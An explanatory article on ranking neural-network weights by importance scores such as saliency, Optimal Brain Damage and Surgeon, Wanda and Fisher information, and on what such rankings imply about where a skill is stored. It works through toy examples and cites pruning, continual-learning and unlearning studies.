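# Ranking a Neural Network's Weights by Importance to Find Where a Skill Is Stored

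## What does it mean to say that certain weights store a skill?

Parameter importance methods score each weight, or adjustable number, in a trained neural network by estimating how much the network's performance on a task depends on it. Researchers rank the weights by score and treat the top ones as the place where the network stores a skill, such as arithmetic or French. Finding this place is called localisation, and the selected part of the network is called a region. Inferring that high-scoring weights store the skill requires care, because "store" can mean several things.

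### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess about the next word. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them by hand.

Most of a model's weights are arranged in matrices, which are tables of numbers. The transformer, the standard design for language models, arranges these matrices in a stack of layers. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual number of layers at 12 to more than 100. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer has two main blocks, and each adds its output to that vector. The attention block moves information between tokens,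 so that the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". It has several attention heads that run in parallel, each weighting the other tokens in its own way. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately. According to Barolo, the MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's weights.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the MLP as two matrices with a simple non-linear function *g* between them:

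FFN(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

Each number that comes out of *g* is the activation of one neuron. A neuron has one column of W_in, which determines the inputs that activate it, and one row of W_out, which is the vector it adds to the token when active. Because neurons and heads each consist of many weights, a result about them does not necessarily apply to single weights. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) also uses "neuron" for any row or column of the attention matrices.

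During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a number that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The gradient contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning takes a pre-trained model, which has already gone through general training, and trains it further on a smaller and narrower dataset.

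### What counts as a skill

In this research, a skill nearly always means performance on a dataset. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) note in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* that recent work equates a skill with the ability to do one fine-tuning task. For mathematics, the dataset is often GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and the skill is the share of problems the model answers correctly.

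A model's accuracy on a single test doesn't measure its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right, or how well it handles inputs that take a different form. Panigrahi and colleagues measured both. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with about 100 million weights, on a task that pairs questions with possible answers. It reached 88.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 10.2%. A version that kept the fine-tuned values of at most 0.01% of the weights was slightly less accurate, at 84.7%, but its probabilities were far more trustworthy, with a calibration error of 1.0%. It also did around 5% better on related datasets whose inputs took a different form.

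A region found with one dataset may matter only for that dataset, not for the skill in general. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) report encouraging evidence on mathematics in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They used GSM8K to pick five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and set the heads' outputs to zero. Accuracy fell by 40.6 percentage points on GSM8K and by 60.2 on a separate arithmetic dataset. But in two smaller Llama models, the heads that the same method picked using a test of hazardous knowledge mattered just as much for MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam. Both tests are multiple choice, and Bair and colleagues suspect that the heads help the models handle that format.

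The format of a question matters for single facts too. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked for the same fact in different formats, such as an open question, a gap to fill or a multiple-choice item, and searched for the heads and neurons behind each combination of fact and format. In OLMo-2-7B, on the official languages of countries, zeroing the components for one combination lowered accuracy on it by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Their search rewarded this kind of separation, so the result shows that separable parts exist but doesn't rule out a shared store. They also have behavioural evidence from training checkpoints of a related 7-billion-weight model. In 47.9% of testable cases, a fact that the model could already produce in one format had not appeared in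 another by the expected point. An identification dataset (the examples on which a method computes its scores) with only one question format may well find only one of several places where a fact is stored.

### Sensitive, necessary and sufficient

Even after the dataset is settled, three claims about a model's weights are easy to confuse. A weight is *sensitive* if a small change to it alters the loss. It is *necessary* if removing it, usually by setting it to zero, destroys the skill. A set of weights is *sufficient* if moving it to another model transfers the skill. The gradient measures sensitivity directly, but testing necessity or sufficiency requires intervening on the model.

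A toy model with four weights shows how they come apart. Suppose the model answers a question correctly whenever a quantity *s* is above zero, and the loss falls steadily as *s* rises, where

s = d × max(a, b) + c − 1

Before fine-tuning, d is 1 and the other weights are 0, so s is −1 and the answer is wrong. Fine-tuning sets a to 2, b to 3 and c to 0.5, and leaves d at 1. Now s is 2.5 and the answer is right.

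| Weight | Does a small change alter the loss? | s after setting the weight to zero | s after copying only this weight into the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | No | 2.5 (right) | 1 (right) |
| b | Yes | 1.5 (right) | 2 (right) |
| c | Yes | 2 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) |
| d | Yes, the most | −0.5 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) |

A ranking by gradient puts weight d first. It is the only weight whose removal alone breaks the answer, but fine-tuning never changed it, and a real model might need such a weight for everything it does. The same ranking puts weight a last, although a can carry the skill by itself. Removing either a or b alone doesn't break the answer, but removing both does (s falls to −0.5), so testing weights one at a time would miss this effect.

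Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point with logic gates. They discuss activations, which researchers can copy from one run of a model into another. If an output needs either A or B, disrupting only one has no effect, and restoring only one is enough to recover the output. If it needs both, disrupting one breaks the output, and restoring only one doesn't recover it. Real transformers contain versions of the "or" case, in which backup heads become active when a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. The backup is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which it compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation (zeroing a component, or replacing its activations with a neutral value) tends to understate a component's importance without hiding it altogether.

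The heads that Bair and colleagues found are necessary for mathematics but not sufficient, since much of the work happens elsewhere in the network. In Qwen 2.5 7B, zeroing five of them lowered the GSM8K score by 60.5 points and scores on general language tests by about one point. But in preliminary experiments that kept the task's heads and disabled most of the others, the model performed poorly.

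Whether a set of weights is sufficient for a skill also depends on the values of the weights around it. Panigrahi and colleagues copied the fine-tuned values of the tiny region in RoBERTa-base into the pre-trained model, a test called grafting, and recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. When they instead set everything outside a region to zero, even regions with 90% of the weights failed. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applies this harsher test to a protein model, zeroing every component except a hypothesised circuit. The claim that 0.01% of the weights hold the skill is therefore true only of the difference that fine-tuning made. Classifying film reviews also requires the ability to read English, which is stored in the other 99.99%.

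A further property, readability, is often mistaken for storage. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that ablating the activation coordinates a probe used to read out an earlier skill did not change accuracy on that skill in any of the 32 cases tested. Those coordinates contained the information, but the model did not depend on them to use it.

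So no single test settles a claim about storage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls for four results together: restoring the component brings the behaviour back, ablating it destroys the behaviour, replacing it with something simpler preserves the behaviour, and the effect carries over to examples outside the original set. Elhelo and colleagues come fairly close to this standard. They test necessity and sufficiency separately and add *specificity*, the requirement that an intervention should not affect other abilities. To test sufficiency, they blanked out the subject of a question and restored only the located activations, which recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy in OLMo-2-7B.

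### From a dataset to a region

Most studies that rank weights follow the same six steps. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) carried out all six on five models with 1 to 8 billion weights each.

1. Choose an identification dataset. Christ and colleagues drew 500 training problems from GSM8K.
2. Score every weight on those examples. They scored the weights in the attention and MLP blocks, using a formula that needs no gradients.
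3. Rank the weights. They did this within each layer, so that every layer contributed.
4. Cut the ranking at a threshold. They tried eight, from the top 0.01% to the top 15%.
5. Intervene on the weights above the threshold. They set them to zero in one experiment and multiplied them by a number slightly above 1 in another.
6. Measure the skill and everything else. They used 200 GSM8K test questions for the skill, and RACE (reading comprehension) and MMLU for the rest.

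Before intervening, the researchers also excluded from the candidates every weight that ranked near the top for RACE or MMLU. In the smallest Llama model, this left between 1.5% and 1.9% of all weights. Zeroing these weights eliminated mathematical performance, while performance on the other tasks fell about as much as it did when the same number of random weights were zeroed. Without the filter, zeroing the top-ranked weights also destroyed performance on the other tasks. Multiplying the filtered weights by the small constant raised GSM8K performance by 4% to 17%, depending on the model.

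The comparison with random weights is a good control, since zeroing any large set does some damage. The choice of threshold is more questionable. Christ and colleagues report the cut-off that performed best for each model, so the size of the region partly reflects a choice based on the results. Bair and colleagues say their five heads are an overestimate to allow for noise. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads alone account for a 35% drop on GSM8K. A figure such as "1.5% of the weights" or "five heads" therefore describes a setting at which the intervention worked, rather than the natural size of the skill.

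Step six also has no obvious end, because a model can lose an ability that no test covers. *SCALPEL* (2026) uses more than two tests on Llama 3.2 1B, reporting the drop on the target task, how well the model predicts held-out Wikipedia text, and its average accuracy on 24 other tasks.

### What people want the ranking for

Engineers who want smaller models can prune the weights that rank lowest in importance. The score in *Math Neurosurgery* comes from a pruning method called Wanda, but Christ and colleagues use it to find the weights that matter most.

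Others want a model to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks overwrites earlier learning. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on three tasks in a row, accuracy on the first task ended at 67.5%, compared with 88.0% for a model trained on that task alone. When they confined each new task to a separate region of the weights, accuracy on the first task ended at 86.5%.

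Some researchers only want to understand the network. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) scores every weight separately for Chinese, English and French to tell shared weights from language-specific ones.

The word "stores" matters most in unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Unlearning needs a *forget set* of examples that show what should go and a *retain set* of examples that show what should stay. In the six steps above, the forget set can also serve as the identification dataset, and the retain set is used to check everything else. Bair and colleagues distinguish unlearning, which has to remove a skill reliably, from their own work, which damages a skill to find out where it is.

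Those aims differ when a model can reach the same answer another way. In Gemma 2 9B, Elhelo and colleagues zeroed the components they had located for facts about which country a landmark is in. When the model had to answer immediately, accuracy fell by between 20% and 72%, depending on the question format. When it could write out intermediate reasoning first, accuracy fell by between 12% and 30%.

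## How is the importance of a single weight calculated?

The most direct way to measure a weight's importance is to set it to zero, run the model on the identification dataset again and record how much the loss rises. This rise is the weight's saliency. Measuring it for every weight takes one pass over the dataset per weight, plus one for the intact model. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) says this takes too much computation to be practical. If each pass took one second, measuring every weight in a model with 7 billion weights would take more than 220 years. Researchers therefore estimate the saliency, and most of their estimates come from one formula.

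### A local formula for the loss

Suppose researchers change the weights of a model by small amounts, collected in a list d. The second-order Taylor expansion, a standard tool of calculus, approximates the resulting change in the loss L:

ΔL ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient, and g·d is each weight's slope times its change, summed over all weights. H is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column per weight. Its diagonal entry H_ii is the curvature for weight i, or how quickly that weight's slope changes as the weight moves. The off-diagonal entry H_ij is the interaction between two weights, or how much a change to weight j alters the slope for weight i. The second term is half the sum of H_ij × d_i × d_j over all pairs of weights. The expansion leaves out terms with third and higher powers of d, which are negligible only when d is small.

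Deleting weight i alone means that d_i is −w_i and every other change is zero. The formula then shrinks to

ΔL_i ≈ −g_i w_i + ½ H_ii w_i²

The scores differ mainly in which part of this they keep, and in which loss they apply it to.

### Optimal Brain Damage keeps the curvature

Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, made three assumptions. Training has converged, so the gradient is zero. The loss is close to quadratic, so the higher terms don't matter. And the effects of separate deletions simply add up, so all the interactions can go. What remains is

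saliency of weight i = ½ H_ii w_i²

The score is high when the loss curves sharply around a weight and the weight is far from zero. Ranking weights by size alone, known as magnitude pruning, is the special case in which the loss has the same curvature for every weight.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 weights that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the loss far less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised the loss too much to plot on the same scale, so magnitude is a crude guide to importance but still better than chance.

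The assumption that training has converged is the weakest of the three for a modern network. Engineers often stop training early to prevent overfitting, which leaves a nonzero gradient, as Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*. They keep both terms of the formula and take the absolute value of the result. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), which applies the expansion to language models, also corrects for a nonzero gradient.

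A slope is also likely in localisation because the scores come from a narrow identification dataset, while the model was trained on a broad mixture. Even at the exact minimum for the mixture, the loss on arithmetic problems alone can have a slope, because the slopes for different kinds of text only need to average to zero.

### First-order saliency keeps the slope

If the slope is large, we can drop the curvature term instead. The estimated change is then −g_i w_i, and its absolute value |w_i g_i| is the first-order saliency.

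Lee and colleagues derived the same product in another way. They attached a switch c_i to every weight, so that the network uses c_i × w_i, where c_i = 1 keeps the weight and c_i = 0 deletes it. They then calculated how fast the loss changes as c_i begins to move away from 1, instead of flipping each switch. By the chain rule, this rate is w_i g_i. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out this step. A single forward and backward pass gives the rate for every weight.

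The switch also shows that the plain gradient gives the effect of adding a small fixed amount to a weight, while the product w_i g_i gives the effect of changing the weight by a small percentage. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) interprets w_i g_i this way in language models with 3 to 12 billion weights.

SNIP was meant for untrained networks. Lee and colleagues scored the random starting weights on a single batch of about a hundred images, deleted the lowest-scoring ones and then trained the network. The absolute value makes sense for that purpose, because they wanted to keep any connection with a strong effect on the loss, in either direction. It is less well suited to localisation, because a weight whose removal would *improve* performance on the task gets the same score as one whose removal would harm it equally,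 and both end up in the region that supposedly stores the skill.

### Wanda replaces the loss with a layer's output

Wanda, the score behind *Math Neurosurgery*, needs neither gradients nor curvature of the model's loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed it for a single weight matrix W. For each token, output i of the matrix is the sum of W_ij × X_j over all inputs j. Deleting W_ij changes that output by W_ij × X_j. Squaring this change, adding it up over all the tokens in the dataset and taking the square root gives the score:

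S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

The norm ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input j. Sun and colleagues describe the method as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage, applied to each neuron separately to preserve that neuron's output rather than the whole model's loss.

The inputs matter because they vary widely in size. In language models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few features of the hidden vectors are about 100 times larger than typical ones, so a small weight on one of these features can affect the output more than a large weight elsewhere. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, and measured its perplexity, a score for prediction error where lower is better. Perplexity rose from 5.68 in the intact model to 17.29 with magnitude pruning and 7.26 with Wanda.

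Part of that advantage comes from comparing each weight only with the others feeding the same output. When Sun and colleagues instead ranked all the weights in a layer together, Wanda's perplexity was 7.95. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (2024), which also adjusts the surviving weights, found the restriction slightly harmful. The same scores can therefore lead to different selections, depending on which weights are ranked together.

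These experiments show that a model can do without many of its low-scoring weights. Christ and colleagues used the top of the ranking to locate a skill, which requires separate evidence. The formula doesn't take into account the correct answers or what later layers do with a weight's output. A weight can score highly for mathematics because mathematical text strongly activates its input, even if the rest of the network doesn't use the result.

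Wanda is also limited in how finely it can distinguish tasks. The dataset affects the formula only through ‖X_j‖, which is the same for every weight that reads input j. Those weights are therefore ranked among themselves by magnitude, whatever the dataset. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights, but only 4,096 of the numbers used to score them change with the task. So when Christ and colleagues compared a ranking for mathematics with one for reading comprehension, any difference came from how strongly the texts activated each input, which affects the scores of all the weights that read it.

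### Three weights, ranked four ways

A small linear model illustrates the disagreements. It multiplies three inputs by the weights 2, 0.5 and 0.9 and adds up the results. The inputs are uncorrelated, with means of zero and mean squares of 0.01, 4 and 1. The loss is half the average squared error, and training has minimized it.

For this loss, H_ij is the average of input i times input j. The interactions are therefore zero, and each weight's curvature is the mean square of its input. For Wanda, the table uses the root mean square instead of the norm, which divides every score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

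| Weight | Mean square of its input | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Wanda | First-order saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 2 | ½ × 0.01 × 2² = 0.02 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 0.5 | ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0.9 | ½ × 1 × 0.9² = 0.405 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 |

Magnitude ranks the first weight highest, then the third, then the second. Optimal Brain Damage gives the reverse order, which is correct in this example because the loss is quadratic and all the method's assumptions hold. Deleting the large first weight raises the loss by only 0.02 because its input is nearly always close to zero.

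First-order saliency cannot rank the weights at the minimum of the loss, because the averaged gradient is zero for every weight and so every score is zero. In practice, a researcher would compute the gradient on a limited sample, where it would be slightly different from zero, and the ranking would depend on which examples were in the sample. If the model still makes errors, taking the absolute value for each example before averaging prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, but the result is no longer an estimate of the change in the average loss.

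Wanda agrees with Optimal Brain Damage because this model has a single layer, whose output is the model's output. In this model, the Optimal Brain Damage score is half the square of the Wanda score. The two methods may disagree in a deeper network. If a later layer multiplied this output by 0.1, the curvatures and the Optimal Brain Damage scores would fall by a factor of 100, but the Wanda scores would not change. This is a reason to be cautious about comparing Wanda scores between layers.

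### Optimal Brain Surgeon accounts for redundancy

Now take a model with two weights, both equal to 1, that multiply the *same* input, whose mean square is 1. The model is again at its minimum loss. Each weight has a curvature of 1, so Optimal Brain Damage gives each a score of ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5.

That is correct for deleting either weight alone. The two scores add up to 1, but deleting both weights raises the loss by 2, because the output falls by twice as much as after one deletion and the loss depends on the square of the fall. In the Taylor formula, the missing 1 comes from the interaction H_12, which Optimal Brain Damage drops.

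There is also a way to delete one of the weights for free. If the other weight doubles to 2, the output doesn't change at all. In the formula, the changes are −1 and +1, and the interaction cancels the two curvature terms:

ΔL = ½ × (1 − 2 + 1) = 0

Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage, first-order saliency and Wanda all give the two weights equal scores, with no sign that one can replace the other.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, built a score for this situation in the early 1990s, called Optimal Brain Surgeon. They too start from a trained network with zero gradient and ignore the terms beyond the second order, but they keep the full Hessian. Deleting weight i fixes only one change, d_i = −w_i. The method then chooses the changes to all the *other* weights that keep the loss as low as possible. The derivation takes three steps:

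1. Minimise ½ dᵀHd subject to d_i + w_i = 0, using a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. This requires Hd + λe_i = 0, where e_i is a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, so d = −λH⁻¹e_i.
2. Insert the constraint d_i = −w_i, which gives λ = w_i / [H⁻¹]_ii. The symbol [H⁻¹]_ii stands for the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian.
3. Put d back into ½ dᵀHd. The smallest possible rise in the loss is w_i² / (2[H⁻¹]_ii).

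If the Hessian has no interactions between weights, as in the three-weight model, [H⁻¹]_ii is 1/H_ii and the score equals that of Optimal Brain Damage. Otherwise the score is the same or lower, because the other weights can be left unchanged if adjusting them wouldn't help.

With two identical inputs, the Hessian has no inverse, because a line of weight values fits the data equally well. Hassibi and Stork note that Hessians normally have no inverse, especially before much pruning, so they add a constant between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ to the diagonal. With 10⁻⁴, each redundant weight scores about 0.0001, and the prescribed adjustment raises the surviving weight to 1.9999.

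Such interactions were common, and every network that Hassibi and Stork examined had a strongly non-diagonal Hessian. One of them had nine weights and computed XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. The network made no errors after Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted its choice and adjusted the remaining weights, but after either of the other deletions it couldn't solve the problem even with more training. On three larger logic problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon matched the accuracy of the best previous networks with 14 weights instead of 58, 15 instead of 39 and 4 instead of 39. These networks are tiny, but the argument doesn't depend on their size.

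For localisation, a low Optimal Brain Surgeon score can be misleading, because it means that the rest of the network could compensate for the weight's removal after the prescribed adjustment. Plain ablation makes no adjustment, so deleting one of the two redundant weights raises the loss by 0.5. For unlearning, the lower score may be more relevant, since further training could make the same adjustment and restore the skill.

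### Synaptic Intelligence adds up credit during training

The scores so far use only the current weights. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) instead records which weights lowered the loss during training. The method holds these important weights near their old values to keep the network from forgetting earlier tasks.

At every training step t, weight i moves by a small amount d_i(t), and the first-order term of the Taylor formula attributes a change of g_i(t) × d_i(t) to that movement. The credit for the whole of training is

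ω_i = −Σ_t g_i(t) × d_i(t)

With exact gradients and very small steps, the weights' credits add up to the total fall in the loss. Zenke and colleagues then divide each credit by the sum of the weight's squared net change over training and a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result determines how strongly later training pulls the weight back.

If training in the three-weight model had started with all the weights at zero and used exact gradients, the credits would be 0.02, 0.5 and 0.405, the same as the Optimal Brain Damage scores. Dividing them by the squared distances gives 0.005, 2 and 0.5, which is half of each curvature. The normalised score therefore measures how much the loss rises when a weight is moved by a given amount, rather than when it is deleted. In the redundant pair, each weight would get a credit of 1, and the two credits would correctly add up to 2, but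 they still wouldn't show that either weight is enough on its own.

These results depend on a quadratic loss. Zenke and colleagues say that for a general loss, where the curvature changes along the path, a weight's importance need not have a simple relation to the curvature at the endpoint.

Noise is a more serious problem. Training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which gives g + σ, where g is the true gradient and σ is noise. The step is proportional to this noisy value. The correct credit for a step is therefore proportional to g × (g + σ), which averages g². The standard calculation gives (g + σ)², which averages g² plus the average of σ², so a weight whose true gradient is zero still gets credit when noise moves it.

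Zenke and colleagues expected this to cause some overestimation. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that the noise accounts for most of the score. He built an unbiased version, which uses independent batches for the gradient and the step, and a version that contains only the bias. On a sequence of image-classification tasks made from the CIFAR datasets, average accuracy was 74.4% with the original score, 72.5% with the unbiased version and 75.1% with the bias alone. The score therefore works for a different reason than the one given in its derivation. Benzing shows that it approximates the square root of Fisher information, a measure based on squared gradients. Larger batches contain less noise, and with batches of 2,048 examples, accuracy with the original score dropped to 70.0%.

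*Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion classification from brain recordings, argues that with especially noisy data, the accumulated score depends on when training stopped and is not a stable measure of importance.

### The cost at billions of weights

Some methods that worked for a few thousand weights in 1990 do not work for current models. The last column below lists what each method needs for a model with 7 billion weights.

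| Score | Formula | What it takes | With 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | \|w_i\| | Only the weights | No data or extra passes |
| First-order saliency | \|w_i g_i\| | A forward and a backward pass | 7 billion gradient values |
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½ H_ii w_i² | A curvature for each weight | 7 billion curvatures |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | w_i² / (2[H⁻¹]_ii) | The inverse of the full Hessian | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries |
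| Wanda | \|W_ij\| × ‖X_j‖ | A forward pass | One norm for each input of each matrix |
| Synaptic Intelligence | Σ_t −g_i(t) d_i(t), normalised | A running record of training | 14 billion stored values |

Le Cun and colleagues could compute the curvatures for their digit network with a procedure similar to ordinary training, using about as much computation as a gradient requires. In large networks, researchers usually substitute an approximation such as Fisher information.

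Computing the full Hessian is infeasible at this size, but working on one matrix at a time is manageable. SparseGPT, a pruning method for language models, applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to the output of each layer. Sun and colleagues timed its scoring on LLaMA-7B at 203.1 seconds, which is still practical, compared with 0.54 seconds for Wanda, excluding the forward pass that both methods share. Removing half the weights gave a perplexity of 7.22 with SparseGPT and 7.26 with Wanda, so the extra information about interactions helped very little at that level of pruning. Both methods estimate damage to a layer's output, not to the model's loss.

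Christ and colleagues chose Wanda partly because they consider gradients computationally infeasible for large models. That claim is too strong for the sizes they studied, since Datta and colleagues computed weight-times-gradient scores on a model with 12 billion weights. The obstacle is memory, because computing gradients requires storing activations and gradients, which a forward pass alone does not.

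*Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) describes the overhead of Synaptic Intelligence as two stored values per weight and a calculation from information that training already produces. The values have to be recorded during training, so a researcher who downloads a finished model can calculate the score for their own fine-tuning, but not for the pre-training in which the model acquired most of its skills.

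### One change, at one point

An Optimal Brain Damage score predicts the effect of deleting one weight from the current model, measured on the identification dataset. First-order saliency is more limited because it extrapolates from an infinitesimal change, and Wanda predicts only the disturbance to one output. Localisation studies, however, use these rankings to delete thousands or millions of weights together, and they attribute the damage to the region as a whole.

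Le Cun and colleagues tested how many weights they could delete before their predictions became inaccurate. They compared the sum of the deleted weights' saliencies with the actual loss. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the network, and then diverged. Interactions between weights mattered more as the number of deletions grew, and higher-order terms mattered more as larger weights were deleted. These tests deleted the network's *least* important weights. A localisation study deletes the highest-scoring ones, for which the changes are less likely to be small, so there is little reason to expect the predictions to hold for as many deletions.

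*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, says that second-order methods assume the Hessian stays constant along the path from the old weights to the new ones. It recommends deleting weights gradually or recalculating the Hessian on the way. Laurent and colleagues tested gradual deletion on three image classifiers, recomputing the scores for the surviving weights in each of up to 140 rounds. More rounds drastically reduced the damage to the loss. When they deleted everything in a single round, with no penalty on large steps, Optimal Brain Damage diverged in all five runs. With many rounds, first-order saliency preserved the loss about as well as the quadratic formula that includes both terms. The network leaves its minimum after the first deletions, so the gradient is no longer zero and carries information again. Because a weight's rank depends on the current state of all the other weights,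 its rank after a hundred rounds can differ from its rank at the start.

The loss is also only a proxy for the skill. When Le Cun and colleagues inspected the saliencies of an older digit network with 10,000 weights, they found large groups of weights that looked expendable and removed a whole layer. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. A small rise in the loss also does not predict how well a network will do after more training. Laurent and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned classifiers and found that the scores that best preserved the loss did not necessarily produce the better networks.

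## What does Fisher information measure, and when does it mislead?

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in a weight. It is the usual substitute for curvature in large networks. Researchers can calculate it from gradients alone, which makes it practical for language models. However, several calculations are called Fisher information, and they can rank the same weights differently.

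### A score that uses the model's own answers

For an input x, such as the beginning of a sentence, a model assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible answer y. The loss for that answer is −log p(y|x), and g_i is its gradient for weight i. The entry of the Fisher information matrix for weights i and j is

F_ij = the average of g_i × g_j

The average is taken over inputs x from the dataset and answers y drawn from the model's own probabilities, without using the correct labels. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives the same definition in statistical terms, as the covariance of the log-likelihood gradient over cases sampled from the model.

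If the weights change by a small amount d, the predicted probabilities move by about ½ dᵀFd, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If only weight i changes, the divergence is about ½ F_ii d_i², so the diagonal entry F_ii, the average of g_i², serves as the weight's importance score.

Nearly everyone keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, because the full matrix has as many entries as the full Hessian. The score therefore ignores interactions between weights, as Optimal Brain Damage does.

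The Fisher matrix equals the expected Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss when the labels come from the model. Researchers care about the loss on real labels. For that loss, the two matrices are equal on average if the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. They are also equal if the model fits the data perfectly, and *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives a bound on the error that shrinks as the fit improves. Away from those conditions, the Fisher matrix captures only part of the curvature. One advantage is that its diagonal is never negative, while the Hessian's can be.

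### Elastic Weight Consolidation

The diagonal Fisher became a popular importance score through Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), a method for learning tasks in sequence. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted a network to learn task B without losing task A. Their method trains on B with an extra penalty:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

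L_B is the loss on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_A,i is its value at the end of task A, and F_i is its diagonal Fisher score on task A. The constant λ sets how much task A counts. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for weights with higher Fisher scores.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The data from task A give a probability distribution over possible weight values, which becomes the starting point for task B. That distribution is intractable, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on θ*_A,i with variance 1/F_i. Under this approximation, a high F_i means that the data from task A confine the weight to a narrow range around θ*_A,i.

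They tested EWC on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected task A fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn task B. With EWC, the network learned task B and retained task A. They also trained networks on sequences of ten Atari games, where a total score of 10 meant human-level play on every game. With ordinary training, the total never reached 1. With EWC, the network learned several games but scored lower than ten networks trained separately, one per game.

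Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher scores did less harm than noise spread evenly, which supports the score. They then restricted the noise to changes that should have no effect according to the Fisher matrix, but it did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-scoring weights. They conclude that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, so it may be a mistake to treat every weight outside an identified region as irrelevant to the skill.

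### Real labels in place of the model's

Computing Fisher information exactly takes a gradient for every possible answer, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. The *empirical Fisher* uses only the gradient for each example's label in the dataset. A model with one weight shows how much this substitution changes the result.

Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions, and its probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The gradient of its loss is (p − y)x, where y is 1 for the label "yes" and 0 for "no". Now take two examples with the same x, for which p is 0.99, one labeled "yes" and the other "no".

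| Probability given to the dataset's label | Contribution to the empirical Fisher | Contribution to the true Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01² × x² = 0.0001x² | 0.0099x² |
| 0.01 | 0.99² × x² = 0.9801x² | 0.0099x² |

The true Fisher is the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on the dataset's label. It averages the squared gradients for the two possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities: 0.99 × 0.0001x² + 0.01 × 0.9801x² = 0.0099x². In this model, this average is also the exact second derivative of the loss. The empirical Fisher is 99 times too small for the well-fitted example and 99 times too large for the badly fitted one.

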